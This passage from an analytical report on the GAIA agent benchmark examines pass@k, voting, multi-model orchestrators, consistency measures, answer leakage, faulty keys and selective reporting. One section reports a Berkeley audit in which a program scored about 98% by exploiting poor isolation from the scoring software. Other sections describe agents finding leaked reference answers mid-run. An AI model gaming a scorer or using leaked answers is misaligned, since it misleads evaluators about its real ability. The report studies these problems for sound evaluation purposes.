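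The evidence suggests that better models and the software that runs them both contributed a lot, and that neither clearly mattered more between 2024 and 2026. Search training has probably increased the model's share since then, because MiroThinker and Tongyi reached high scores with simple loops. Their results are text-only or uncertain, so it is unclear how well such loops would do on all of GAIA.

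None of these experiments reaches the official leaderboard's top score of 93%. According to Steel.dev's tracker, the leading entries are agents that combine several models, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude, so their scores can't be credited to any single model.

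## Repeated attempts, voting and mixtures of models

An agent can answer a GAIA question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Developers therefore often run an agent several times and choose among its answers, which added about five points to the score of OpenAI's deep research. Most leading entries also combine models from several companies, so their scores measure whole systems rather than single models. Repeated runs can also show how dependable an agent is, although an agent that always fails gets a perfect score on the usual measure of consistency.

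### Why the same agent gives different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model then picks a token, usually partly at random. A setting called **temperature** controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make an agent fully repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of zero for every model that allowed it, and results still varied between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can decide which one the model selects.

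A different word in an agent's search query can bring up different pages and alter the rest of the run. The web also changes between runs, and tools sometimes fail. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, infrastructure failures left three or four questions unanswered in each of two extra runs on the Level 1 questions.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how results varied across repeated runs on 27 GAIA questions, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano with web search. A single run got 17 right, or 63%. Over many runs, the average was about 54%. Only about six questions had an estimated success rate above 90%, and at least one had a rate near zero. Part of the drop may come from different settings, because the model always chose the most probable token in the single run but not in the repeated runs.

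### What pass@k counts

**Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by making *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the number of correct ones, *c*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of these choices in which every attempt is wrong.

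Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a question and two are correct. There are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to choose three attempts. Only one of those groups has no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Pass@1 is 2/5 = 0.4. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its questions.

With the 40% success rate, 1 − 0.6³ gives a 0.784 chance of at least one success in three attempts. This method underestimates that chance on average, because it ignores the uncertainty in a success rate measured from only a few attempts.

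Agents with the same pass@1 on a benchmark can have different pass@3 scores. An agent with a pass@1 of 47% would have a pass@3 of 85% if it had a 47% chance on every question, but only 47% if it always solved the same questions and never solved the others. Real agents fall in between. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four scaffolds with three models on the validation set in *AOrchestra*. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@3, in per cent.

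| Scaffold | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 49.1 → 66.1 | 46.7 → 71.5 | 47.9 → 62.4 |
| OpenHands | 66.1 → 72.7 | 63.6 → 72.1 | 54.5 → 61.2 |
| Mini-SWE | 58.2 → 68.5 | 50.3 → 63.6 | 40.6 → 60.0 |
| AOrchestra | 80.0 → 86.1 | 67.9 → 80.0 | 60.6 → 73.9 |

Counting three attempts instead of one raised scores by 6 to 25 points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenHands (an open-source agent built mainly for software work) beat the plain ReAct loop by 17 points on one attempt (pass@1), but by only one question on three (pass@3). OpenHands seems to have made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer, without greatly increasing the number it could answer at all.

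*JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists gains of seven or eight points from extra attempts for three agents: JoyAgent rose from 75.2% to 82.4%, MiroFlow from 74.5% to 82.4% and OAgent from 66.7% to 73.9%. With one attempt per question (pass@1), JoyAgent missed seven questions at Level 1, 19 at Level 2 and 15 at Level 3. With three attempts (pass@3), it solved 12 of these 41, but the report doesn't give their levels, so it is unclear whether extra attempts help most with the hardest questions.

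Because each JoyAgent attempt already combines the work of two agents, its pass@3 amounts to six tries at the question.

### Choosing an answer without the key

Pass@k shows what an agent can do at its best, but a user can't get that score without some way to recognise the correct answer. In software work, a user can often run a test and retry until it passes. A GAIA question has no such test, so anyone without the answer key would have to redo much of the research to check an answer.

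In a **majority vote**, or cons@k, the agent makes *k* attempts and submits its most frequent answer. Alternatively, a model can read the candidate answers and the evidence behind them, then pick one. Neither method needs an answer key.

The clinical trial question from GAIA's Level 1, whose correct answer is 90, shows how the methods differ. Suppose five attempts give 90, 90, 100, 100 and 100, because three of them mistakenly report the planned enrolment (100 is a made-up figure). Pass@3 is 0.9, as in the calculation above. A majority vote submits 100, which is wrong. A model comparing the attempts might identify 100 as the planned enrolment and choose 90, but it might also choose 100 because most attempts gave that answer.

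Voting helps on questions that the agent usually gets right and hurts on some that it usually gets wrong. If three independent attempts each have a 60% chance of being right and all wrong attempts give the same answer, the vote is right 65% of the time. If each attempt has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 35% of the time. Pass@3, the chance that at least one of the three attempts is right, would be 94% and 78% in these two cases.

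Voting works better when the wrong answers differ. If an agent gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win nearly every vote over 64 attempts. GAIA's open-ended answers allow for many different mistakes, but a misleading page or an ambiguous phrase can lead many attempts to the same one. The program counting the votes also needs to treat "St. Petersburg" and "Saint Petersburg" as the same answer, or it may split the correct votes.

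According to Steel.dev's tracker, voting over 64 attempts raised deep research's score from 67.36% to 72.57%, or about nine more correct answers out of 165. With this many attempts, a vote usually picks the answer the agent is most likely to give. That answer was apparently wrong for about 27% of the questions, so more attempts would probably have added little.

Each additional attempt adds to the cost of voting. OpenAI did not say what its 64 attempts cost, but Kapoor and colleagues paid $122 to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet High once on the same 165 questions. At that price, 64 runs would cost about $7,800.

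Using a model to choose between answers can be much cheaper. With a critic model that compares the work of its two agents, JoyAgent got six more answers right than its better agent did alone. A critic that can only pick from existing answers can't score higher than the share of questions for which at least one of those answers is correct. JoyAgent's critic could also fix an answer's format, which might get a few answers accepted that GAIA's grading program would have rejected.

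### How leading entries combine models

Combining different models could make voting and checking more effective, because two models may make different mistakes. However, Rabanser and colleagues caution that the classical theory of voting assumes independent errors, while language models often share training data and fail in similar ways. Developers may also combine models because one is better at reading images or writing code, or because a cheaper one is good enough for simple steps.

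Steel.dev's tracker describes the models behind 13 of its 18 official entries from April 2026, and all 13 entries combine several models. OPS-Agentic-Search, from Alibaba Cloud, uses Qwen, Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi models. It was tied for first place at 92.4% with openJiuwen-deepagent, which gives each model a fixed job. GPT-5 runs the main agent, o3 provides hints and summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude work inside some of the tools.

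Using more models does not necessarily raise the score much. Another openJiuwen entry, listed with only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 91.7%, with two fewer correct answers out of 301 than the entry listed with more models.

### ToolOrchestra, a small model that directs larger ones

Instead of giving each model a fixed job, an agent can decide which model to use at every step. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a small model to make this decision. Their Orchestrator-8B has 8 billion parameters and started as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The researchers, from the chip company NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, gave it three kinds of tools:

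- **Basic tools** such as web search, a search of stored documents and a program that runs Python code.
- **Specialist models** for mathematics and for writing code.
- **General-purpose models**, including GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5 mini and two open-weight models.

Orchestrator-8B is given each larger model as another tool, with a name and a written description. To write the description, the researchers recorded the larger model attempting ten training tasks and had another model summarise what the larger model did well and badly. At each turn, Orchestrator-8B reasons about the task, chooses a tool and gives it instructions. It then reads the result and chooses again, for up to 50 turns.

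Training was necessary because existing models were bad at choosing which model to use. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to direct the other models, it sent most of the work to GPT-5 mini. The original Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, regardless of cost.

The researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about tools. A wrong answer always earned zero. For a correct answer, the reward was a weighted sum of these quantities, each scaled from 0 to 1 within the batch of attempts.

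Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, cost has a weight of 0.5 and nothing else counts. Three attempts at a task might then earn these rewards:

| Attempt | Cost | Cost score (cheapest = 1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 cents | 0.8 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Correct | 30 cents | 0 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0 |
| Wrong | 5 cents | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.8. Training therefore makes both correct attempts more likely, especially the cheaper one, and makes the wrong attempt less likely even though it cost the least. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task so that the model would learn to weigh its options rather than memorise one routine. According to NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, training used only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts.

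Su and colleagues tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has difficult questions from many academic subjects; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in conversations. The costs below are averages for HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE, % | FRAMES, % | τ²-Bench, % | Cents per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 3.2 | 24.2 | – | 0.2 |
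| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

On HLE, access to other models raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points, and training raised it another 6.5 while cutting the cost by two-thirds. Most of the problem-solving ability therefore came from the larger models. But access to those models was not enough, since GPT-5 scored 14 points lower on HLE when it could call other models than when it had only basic tools.

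These tests did not include GAIA. NVIDIA later submitted a system built around the small model to GAIA's official leaderboard, where it scored 90.4%. The system's cost on GAIA is unknown, and the savings on HLE and FRAMES may not carry over to GAIA's long web searches. NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* project page lists web interaction among the areas the researchers had not evaluated.

CustomGPT.ai's top entry from June 2026 used the same small model as NVIDIA's entry. Hugging Face also lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model, for CustomGPT.ai's entry. It scored 93.4%, with nine more correct answers than NVIDIA's, so the small model can't account for the difference.

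### What orchestrators add on GAIA itself

Ruan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from GAIA. In their system, AOrchestra, the main agent never searches or runs code. For each part of the task, it creates a new agent by specifying an instruction, the relevant background, a set of tools and a model. It then reads that agent's report and either creates another agent or gives the final answer.

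Wizwand's *Agentic Orchestration on GAIA*, a list of published results, includes several versions of AOrchestra. With Gemini 3 Flash handling the subtasks, the system scored 57.0% when Qwen3-8B directed the work without fine-tuning and 80.0% when Gemini 3 Flash directed it, a difference of 23 points, or 38 questions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on expert examples raised its score to 68.5%, but the average cost also rose, from 0.36 to 0.68 (presumably dollars per question). Unlike ToolOrchestra's training, this fine-tuning did not penalize cost.

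In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite the main agent's instructions after reviewing its results and spending. This raised pass@1 by three points and lowered the average cost by 18.5%. The version that scored 80% cost 0.79 per question. If that figure is in dollars, the total for the validation set is about $130, close to what Kapoor and colleagues paid for a 64% score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet High.

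### Lemon Agent, an entry with three models

Lenovo's Lemon Agent, which scored 91.4% in February 2026, combines GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and o3. According to the *Lemon Agent Technical Report*, an orchestrator first checks whether a question has independent parts. If it does, several workers can handle them at the same time. Otherwise, the orchestrator normally uses one. Each worker can make up to five tool calls at once, such as searches, but makes them one at a time when each step depends on the last.

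Image models often shrink large pictures, which can make small details unreadable. Lemon Agent therefore first has the image model assess whether a closer view is needed. If so, the model gives the corners of the relevant area, and the program crops that area from the original picture and sends it back at higher resolution. For questions about places, another tool joins four street-level photographs into a panorama, so the agent doesn't have to turn the camera step by step.

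Lemon Agent also keeps a memory of useful code, methods and decisions from earlier runs, including failed ones. Later attempts are therefore not independent of earlier ones, so a rise in the score over several attempts may reflect learning as well as luck.

An earlier version of Lemon Agent scored 88.4%. The tracker lists the same three models for both versions, but the later one answered nine more questions correctly. The improvement could have come from better tools, the memory or a different division of work between the models. It could also have been a lucky run, since the leaderboard shows only the best run.

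Developers would have to replace a particular model while keeping everything else the same to learn how much it contributed, and the result would apply only to that system. The official leaderboard also doesn't list costs, so readers can't tell from it whether an extra model was worth paying for.

### Measuring consistency from run to run

Rabanser and colleagues studied how dependable agents are by running 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026, and all used the HAL Generalist Agent scaffold.

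Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on every task, because users can learn where the first one fails. To capture this, the researchers defined **outcome consistency** as the average over all questions of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent answered the question correctly. With five runs, a question scores 1 if the agent is right every time or wrong every time. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that solves one question five times, another four times and a third not at all has an outcome consistency of (1 + 0.36 + 1)/3 = 0.79.

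Outcome consistency counts consistent failure as much as consistent success. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent answered 79.2% of questions correctly and the least accurate 12.9%, but both had an outcome consistency of 0.84.

The formula also makes it possible to work out how often two runs disagree. With five runs per question, this is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency), which comes to 10% of questions for both agents. Combining this with each agent's average accuracy gives the chance that a success or a failure will happen again on another run:

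| Accuracy, % | Outcome consistency | Two runs disagree, % | A success repeats, % | A failure repeats, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2 | 0.84 | 10 | 94 | 76 |
| 62.8 | 0.60 | 25 | 80 | 66 |
| 34.4 | 0.58 | 26 | 62 | 80 |
| 12.9 | 0.84 | 10 | 61 | 94 |

When the best agent answers a question correctly, it will probably do so again on another run. The worst agent is consistent mainly in its failures. The best agent's failures are less certain to repeat, and another run would get the question right about a quarter of the time, so extra attempts can still help a strong agent.

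Voting can raise outcome consistency without improving accuracy. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of answering correctly on each of half the questions and a 20% chance on each of the others. If all wrong answers to a question agree, a vote over five attempts would change these chances to about 94% and 6%. Accuracy would stay at 50%, but outcome consistency over many votes would rise from 0.36 to 0.78.

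### Whether reliability lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, and barely any on GAIA. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changes such as tool failures or rephrased questions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Outcome consistency hides some progress because consistent failure also raises the score. The seven agents with accuracy below 35% averaged 0.71, the same as the four between 45% and 65%. Only the four most accurate agents did better, at 0.84. The chance that an agent repeats a success rises more steadily, from 60–78% in the lowest group to 80–86% in the middle and 93–94% at the top. Some of that rise is automatic, though, because an agent that succeeds more often will also repeat its successes more often.

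This can't explain the whole finding, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. Many agents also already had near-perfect scores for handling tool failures and changes in data formats, which left little room for improvement.

Comparing the most and least accurate agents gives a rough check. The most accurate agent scored 0.84 for overall reliability and the least accurate scored 0.69, so the most accurate was about half as far from a perfect score. Its error rate was 21%, about three-quarters lower than the least accurate agent's 87%. By this comparison, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest. This check uses only two agents, while the researchers looked at the trend by release date.

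The strongest support for their conclusion comes from a measure on which an agent can't score well just by failing consistently. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then calculated how often a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The least accurate agent scored 0.73, while the most accurate scored 0.57, the lowest of all 15. The most accurate agent's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to which of its answers to trust.

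## Leaked answers, faulty keys and selective reporting

A GAIA score can rise without any gain in ability if the agent comes across the answers or its developers publish only their luckiest run. Each seems to add a few percentage points, far too little to explain a rise from 15% to 93%. Faulty answer keys mostly lower scores, because they mark correct answers as wrong. Together, these problems make the order of the leading entries unreliable and validation scores above about 90% hard to interpret.

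### Answers that turn up in a search

GAIA's validation answers are public, so an agent with a search tool may find them while working on a question. Bing once indexed the dataset's Hugging Face page, and some of its search results showed a question next to its answer, so an agent could see the answer without opening the page. Hugging Face then put the dataset behind its access form, but that can't remove copies people have already posted elsewhere.

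Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured such leaks on six medical benchmarks, mostly with Tongyi DeepResearch. They distinguished three kinds, from mildest to most serious:

- The search results include addresses that point to the benchmark or to exam sites.
- The agent opens a page with the question or its source passage, but without the answer.
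- The agent opens a page with both the question and the answer.

On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with many copies online, the agent retrieved the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). It got 97.5% right on the 324 of these where the second kind of leak did not also occur. Leaked answers raised its total score by much less than 24 points, because it would have answered most of these questions correctly anyway. It scored 84.4% on questions where it saw only suspicious addresses. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, seeing the answer added about 13 points, which would raise the overall score by about three points if the gain was the same on all questions with leaked answers. Wang and colleagues gave their highest estimate for any benchmark, 4%, for biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

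Kapoor and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their agents' logs, though not on GAIA. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent found a reference answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Some agents ignored the answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which found one in the dataset, and GPT-4.1, which found one in a paper's summary. An audit that checks only which pages an agent saw will therefore flag some runs in which the leak made no difference.

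In the logs, the researchers also found a leak in the official code for TAU-bench, a customer service test. One agent came with worked examples to guide the model, and some of these were actual test questions. By then the researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs, which they discarded.

The most direct measurement of leakage on GAIA comes from *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, the July 2026 paper in which Leni evaluated its own product. The company searched all 803 of its stored validation runs for the addresses of pages known to contain GAIA material and found them in 25 runs, covering 12 questions. In nearly every case, the address appeared in search results and the agent did not open the page.

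Seven of those 25 runs counted towards Leni's score of 75.2%, and all seven had the right answer. Treating them as failures lowers the score from 124 correct answers to 117, or 70.9%.

The real effect was probably smaller. Leni's agent got 117 of the other 158 questions right, or 74%. At that rate, it would have solved about five of the seven without the leaks, and all seven about one time in eight. On this estimate, the leaks added about two correct answers, or one percentage point.

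The 70.9% figure is a lower bound only if all leaks came from pages on the company's list. The search would have missed an answer copied to an obscure forum, and it could not detect answers that a base model had learned in training. The company also checked 30,104 messages from users of its product, a source of training data for its smaller models. Four nearly matched benchmark questions, including two from GAIA. The company traced all four to internal testing and said it excludes those accounts from training.

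If agents had come to rely on leaked answers, the gap between their validation scores and their scores on the hidden test set should have grown over time. In log-odds, validation scores were higher by 0.23 to 0.50 for four agents from 2024 (FRIDAY, the AutoGen agent, Sibyl and Omne). For two later agents, JoyAgent and AgentOrchestra, the gaps were 0.40 and 0.54. The later gaps are larger on average, but each figure has a standard error of at least 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance.

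### A score of 98% without solving the tasks

A program built to cheat can gain far more than an agent that stumbles on an answer. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that such a program had scored about 98% on GAIA's validation questions without solving any of them. They audited eight benchmarks, and the program scored about 100% on six of the others and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). The researchers blamed poor isolation between the systems being tested and the software that scores them.

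The audit shows that someone could get a near-perfect validation score with a system that can't solve the questions, but it is not evidence that any developer did so. Most published validation scores are well below 98%, and they are usually lowest at Level 3, the hardest level. A program that only copied answers should do as well on hard questions as on easy ones.

Hugging Face closed its validation ranking as "no longer informative", probably because every entrant has the answer key. Developers still publish validation scores in papers and company posts, where readers must trust the developers' own precautions.

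### What withheld test answers can and can't prevent

Hugging Face has never published the answers to the 301 test questions, which rules out the simplest kind of leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides leaks into five types by the safeguard each one gets around. Withholding the answers stops only the first type. The table applies these types to GAIA's test set.

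| Type | What reaches the system | What it could mean for GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question and its answer, through training | Withholding the answers prevents this |
| Derivative | The source behind the question, through training | The model remembers a Wikipedia page and skips the search |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known later, through training | Rarely matters, because GAIA asks about settled facts |
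| Distributional | Many similar questions, through training | The model has practised on imitations of GAIA |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | The agent finds a page where someone has posted a solution |

Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only when it lets a system get the score without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. A model that already knows how long Ed White spent in space can skip one search on the astronaut question, but it still has to complete the other steps. They also list questions that combine several sources as one remedy for derivative leaks, and GAIA has many such questions.

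Training on similar questions is harder to judge. The developers of Tongyi DeepResearch and MiroThinker, for example, trained their models on many artificial questions much like GAIA's. This may have taught the models to search well, which is the skill GAIA tests, but it may also have taught them habits that work only on questions of this kind.

Angulo and colleagues suggest telling the difference by changing the names and numbers in each question, or adding irrelevant details, and seeing whether the score falls. Repeated runs on Princeton HAL's benchmark page provide a partial check, in which the four most accurate agents scored between 0.77 and 0.96 out of 1 for robustness to changes in the prompt. Their results therefore depended somewhat on wording, but this check can't detect memorised answers because rewording a question doesn't change its answer.

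Acquired leaks depend on what an agent does in a particular run, so GAIA's creators can't rule them out in advance, and someone has to read the record of the run to check for them. On GAIA's leaderboard, Hugging Face requires only a question number and an answer for each question. The agent's reasoning is optional, and if developers leave it out, nobody outside the team can check how the agent got its answers.

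Anyone who accepts the dataset's terms can also see the test questions. A dishonest team could hire people to answer them and store those answers in its agent. Withholding the official answers would not prevent this, though there is no evidence that any team has done it.

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents, including developers' own reports and research papers on evaluation, and none of the documents addressed all five types of leak. The coders often disagreed about which items applied to a document, so the detailed counts are uncertain.

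### Wrong, ambiguous and outdated keys

In July 2026, anivenu audited all 165 validation questions and judged 27 of them (16.4%) to be defective. The corrected version, GAIA-Verified, leaves out 18 that were beyond repair and changes the answers to nine others, so it has 147 questions. The audit sorts the defects into four kinds:

- The source has changed or disappeared. For example, a database has recalculated its figures or a website has deleted a page.
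- The question, read literally, leads to a different answer from the one in the key.
- The annotator made a mistake, and the key was wrong from the start.
- The key breaks GAIA's own format rules. Two keys require an article such as "the".

Most of the defects come from changed sources and loose wording, and only a minority come from annotators' mistakes. There is no count of defects by level, though a question that relies on more pages can go wrong in more ways.

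Another auditor might judge some questions differently, especially on wording. Users on the dataset's Hugging Face discussion page have also named at least four validation questions whose answers they believe are wrong.

A more general assessment comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They wrote a checklist for tests of AI agents and applied it to ten benchmarks, including GAIA. GAIA met 15 of the 25 items that applied to it:

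| Part of the checklist | Items met | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a correct mark means success | 2 of 2 | None |
| Whether the tasks are sound | 6 of 10 | No fixed tool versions, no standard way to handle failed services, no automatic solver to prove that the tasks work |
| Reporting | 7 of 13 | No plan to update the questions, no estimate of the effect of errors, no significance tests |

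Some of these verdicts are doubtful. Zhu and colleagues gave GAIA credit for an environment that doesn't change over time, although its questions depend on the live web and anivenu found many that had gone out of date. They also gave it credit for keeping answers away from agents, which is not true of the validation set. But they marked GAIA down for having no protection against contamination, even though it has a private test set, which earned two other benchmarks, BIRD and SWE-Lancer, credit on the same item.

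Like GAIA, the OSWorld benchmark has aged. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. The broken tasks lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

GAIA's answer keys have probably become less accurate since 2023 because web pages keep changing. That would have lowered later agents' scores more than early ones', so faulty keys can't explain the rise in scores. They also complicate the comparison with people, who scored 92% in 2023, when the sources had changed less. The same people might score lower if they tried again now.

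### The highest score an honest system could reach

A system that honestly works out its answers will still sometimes match a faulty key. It might find an archived copy of a page that has since changed, or read an ambiguous question the way the annotator did. The second kind of match should be fairly common, because Mialon and colleagues kept only questions that at least one new annotator had answered the same way as the key.

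Let *d* be the share of questions with defects and *m* the share of those on which a perfect honest system would still match the key. Its highest possible score is then

1 − *d*(1 − *m*)

With anivenu's 27 defective questions out of 165, this gives:

| Defective questions on which the system matches the key | Correct answers | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 83.6% |
| Half | 151 or 152 | About 92% |
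| The 18 that anivenu removed, but not the nine corrected ones | 156 | 94.5% |

AgentOrchestra reported a validation score of 93.3%, or 154 correct answers. Even if it got every sound question right, it must have matched at least 16 of the 27 defective keys. Perhaps the audit was too strict and many of those answers can still be reached. Leaked answers or more lenient grading could also explain the result.

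The questions whose answer keys were wrong from the start could help distinguish these explanations. An agent that works out its answers should usually fail these questions, so one that matches most of the wrong keys has probably seen them. This check isn't conclusive, because an agent might make the same mistake as the annotator.

Nobody outside Hugging Face can audit the test set's answer keys. If they are defective at the same rate as the validation set's, about 49 of the 301 test questions are affected, and CustomGPT.ai's 281 correct answers include at least 29 that match defective keys. The number of defective questions could easily be anywhere from 35 to 69, because the estimate is based on only 165 validation questions.

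The highest score a system could honestly earn is therefore probably 92% to 95%, assuming that a perfect system would match between half and two-thirds of the faulty keys. The leading entries already score in this range, and some of their remaining errors may be correct answers marked wrong because of faulty keys. A score close to 100% would be suspicious.

Zhu and colleagues offer another correction for faulty keys, but it does not suit GAIA. If *e* is the share of wrong keys and *p*₀ the measured score, they estimate the true success rate as

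*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*₀

They illustrated the formula with BIRD, a test of database queries. The formula assumes that a wrong key reverses every verdict, so any answer marked wrong on a faulty question was really right. With 16.4% wrong keys, it would raise GPT-4's 2023 GAIA score from 15% to 26%. But GPT-4 failed most questions because it couldn't do them, and a faulty key doesn't make a failed attempt correct. The formula would also cut CustomGPT.ai's score from 93% to 79%, because it counts every match with a faulty key as an error, even when the agent read the question as the annotator did.

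### How much the best of several runs gains

GAIA's leaderboard shows only the best run, and the name of CustomGPT.ai's top entry ends in "v22". This suggests that the team had many versions to choose from, though it doesn't show how many times the team submitted. Even if all the versions were equally good, the one with the highest score would tend to be the luckiest.

A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose that two runs of the same agent disagree on a share *D* of the questions, meaning that one run is right and the other wrong. If luck on one question is independent of luck on the others, the standard deviation of the number of correct answers, out of *n* questions, is

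√(*nD*/2)

The most accurate agent in the study by Rabanser and colleagues got different results between runs on about 10% of questions. On 301 questions, its number of correct answers would vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(301 × 0.10/2), or 3.9 answers (1.3 percentage points). An agent with 63% accuracy got different results on 25% of questions, which would give a standard deviation of 6.1 answers (2.0 points).

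If scores are normally distributed, the best of several equally good runs is expected to beat the average run by 0.56 standard deviations for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.91 for 22 and 2.51 for 100.

| Equally good runs | Extra correct answers, steady agent (*D* = 10%) | Gain in points, steady agent | Gain in points, less steady agent (*D* = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
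| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 22 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

If CustomGPT.ai had submitted 22 equally good versions, luck alone would have given the best one about seven extra correct answers. In April 2026, CustomGPT.ai led the entries tied at 92.4% by three correct answers. Its later versions may well have been better than the earlier ones, in which case luck explains less of the result, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much less.

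The same calculation applies to the two versions of Lemon Agent, which scored 88.4% and 91.4%, a difference of nine correct answers. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in ten, so the later version was probably better, but the evidence is not strong.

Selection inflated Leni's withdrawn score of 77.6% (128 correct answers). *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* reports that the Level 1 part of that score was the best of three runs, and the Level 3 part combined results from more than one round of testing. Choosing one run per question by a fixed rule gave 124 correct answers, so the selection had added 2.4 percentage points. The authors attributed the error to how they had added up the results.

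Repeated submission can also raise a score in a way the table doesn't show. Developers learn their test score after each submission. If they keep the changes that raise it and drop the others, they gradually fit the agent to these 301 questions without seeing any answers. Only some of those changes would also help on new questions.

Running every agent several times and reporting the average would remove most of the luck, but Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their own tests only once because repeating them was too expensive. They did not pick the best of several runs, so their scores are noisy but not biased upwards in this way.

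### Which comparisons hold up

Most of the rise in scores on the hidden test set remains after allowing for all three problems. If CustomGPT.ai's 93.4% was the best of 100 equally good runs, selection would account for 3.2 points. If leaks added another 4.3 points, the upper limit in Leni's audit of its own agent, the corrected score would still be about 86%, compared with 35% for Sibyl in July 2024. Correcting for faulty keys would probably increase the difference. The rise also doesn't depend on one company's honesty, because 18 official entries had scored at least 86.7% by April 2026.

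Large differences between two versions of the same agent are also fairly reliable when one team tested both under the same conditions, because both versions face the same faulty keys and can find the same leaked pages. When Hugging Face switched its agent from writing code to filling in JSON forms, the agent answered about 37 fewer validation questions correctly. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 13, even if two runs of the same agent had different results on a quarter of the questions.

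Comparisons between older and newer models on the validation set are less reliable, because newer models have had more chances to see the public answers in training. This concern applies to the wide range of scores in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, though luck explains little of that range because they averaged five runs for each model. It also applies to the 19-point gain that Zhang and colleagues measured when they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leaks would have to add far more than the few points measured so far to explain either difference, but none of those measurements covers leaks through training.

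A gap of two or three points between leading entries on the test set could come from luck or from the number of versions each team tried, so it is not reliable evidence that one system is better.

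## Why Level 3 held out longest

Level 3 was the last level where agents scored above zero, and probably the last where they passed 50%. This seems to be mainly because its questions take more steps. If a system makes a fatal error on a fixed share of its steps, it fails long questions much more often than short ones, and this assumption roughly reproduces the scores at all three levels in both 2023 and 2026. Images, video and awkward websites also cause failures, but in the one study that counts causes by level, nearly all of those failures came at Levels 1 and 2. Ambiguous questions probably explained little in 2025, though they may make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Level 3 has so few questions that its gap with Level 2 in June 2026 could be due to chance.

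### How errors multiply over a long question

Suppose that a system gets each step right with probability *p*, that errors on different steps are independent, and that any error ruins the answer. Its chance of answering a question with *n* steps is then

*p*ⁿ

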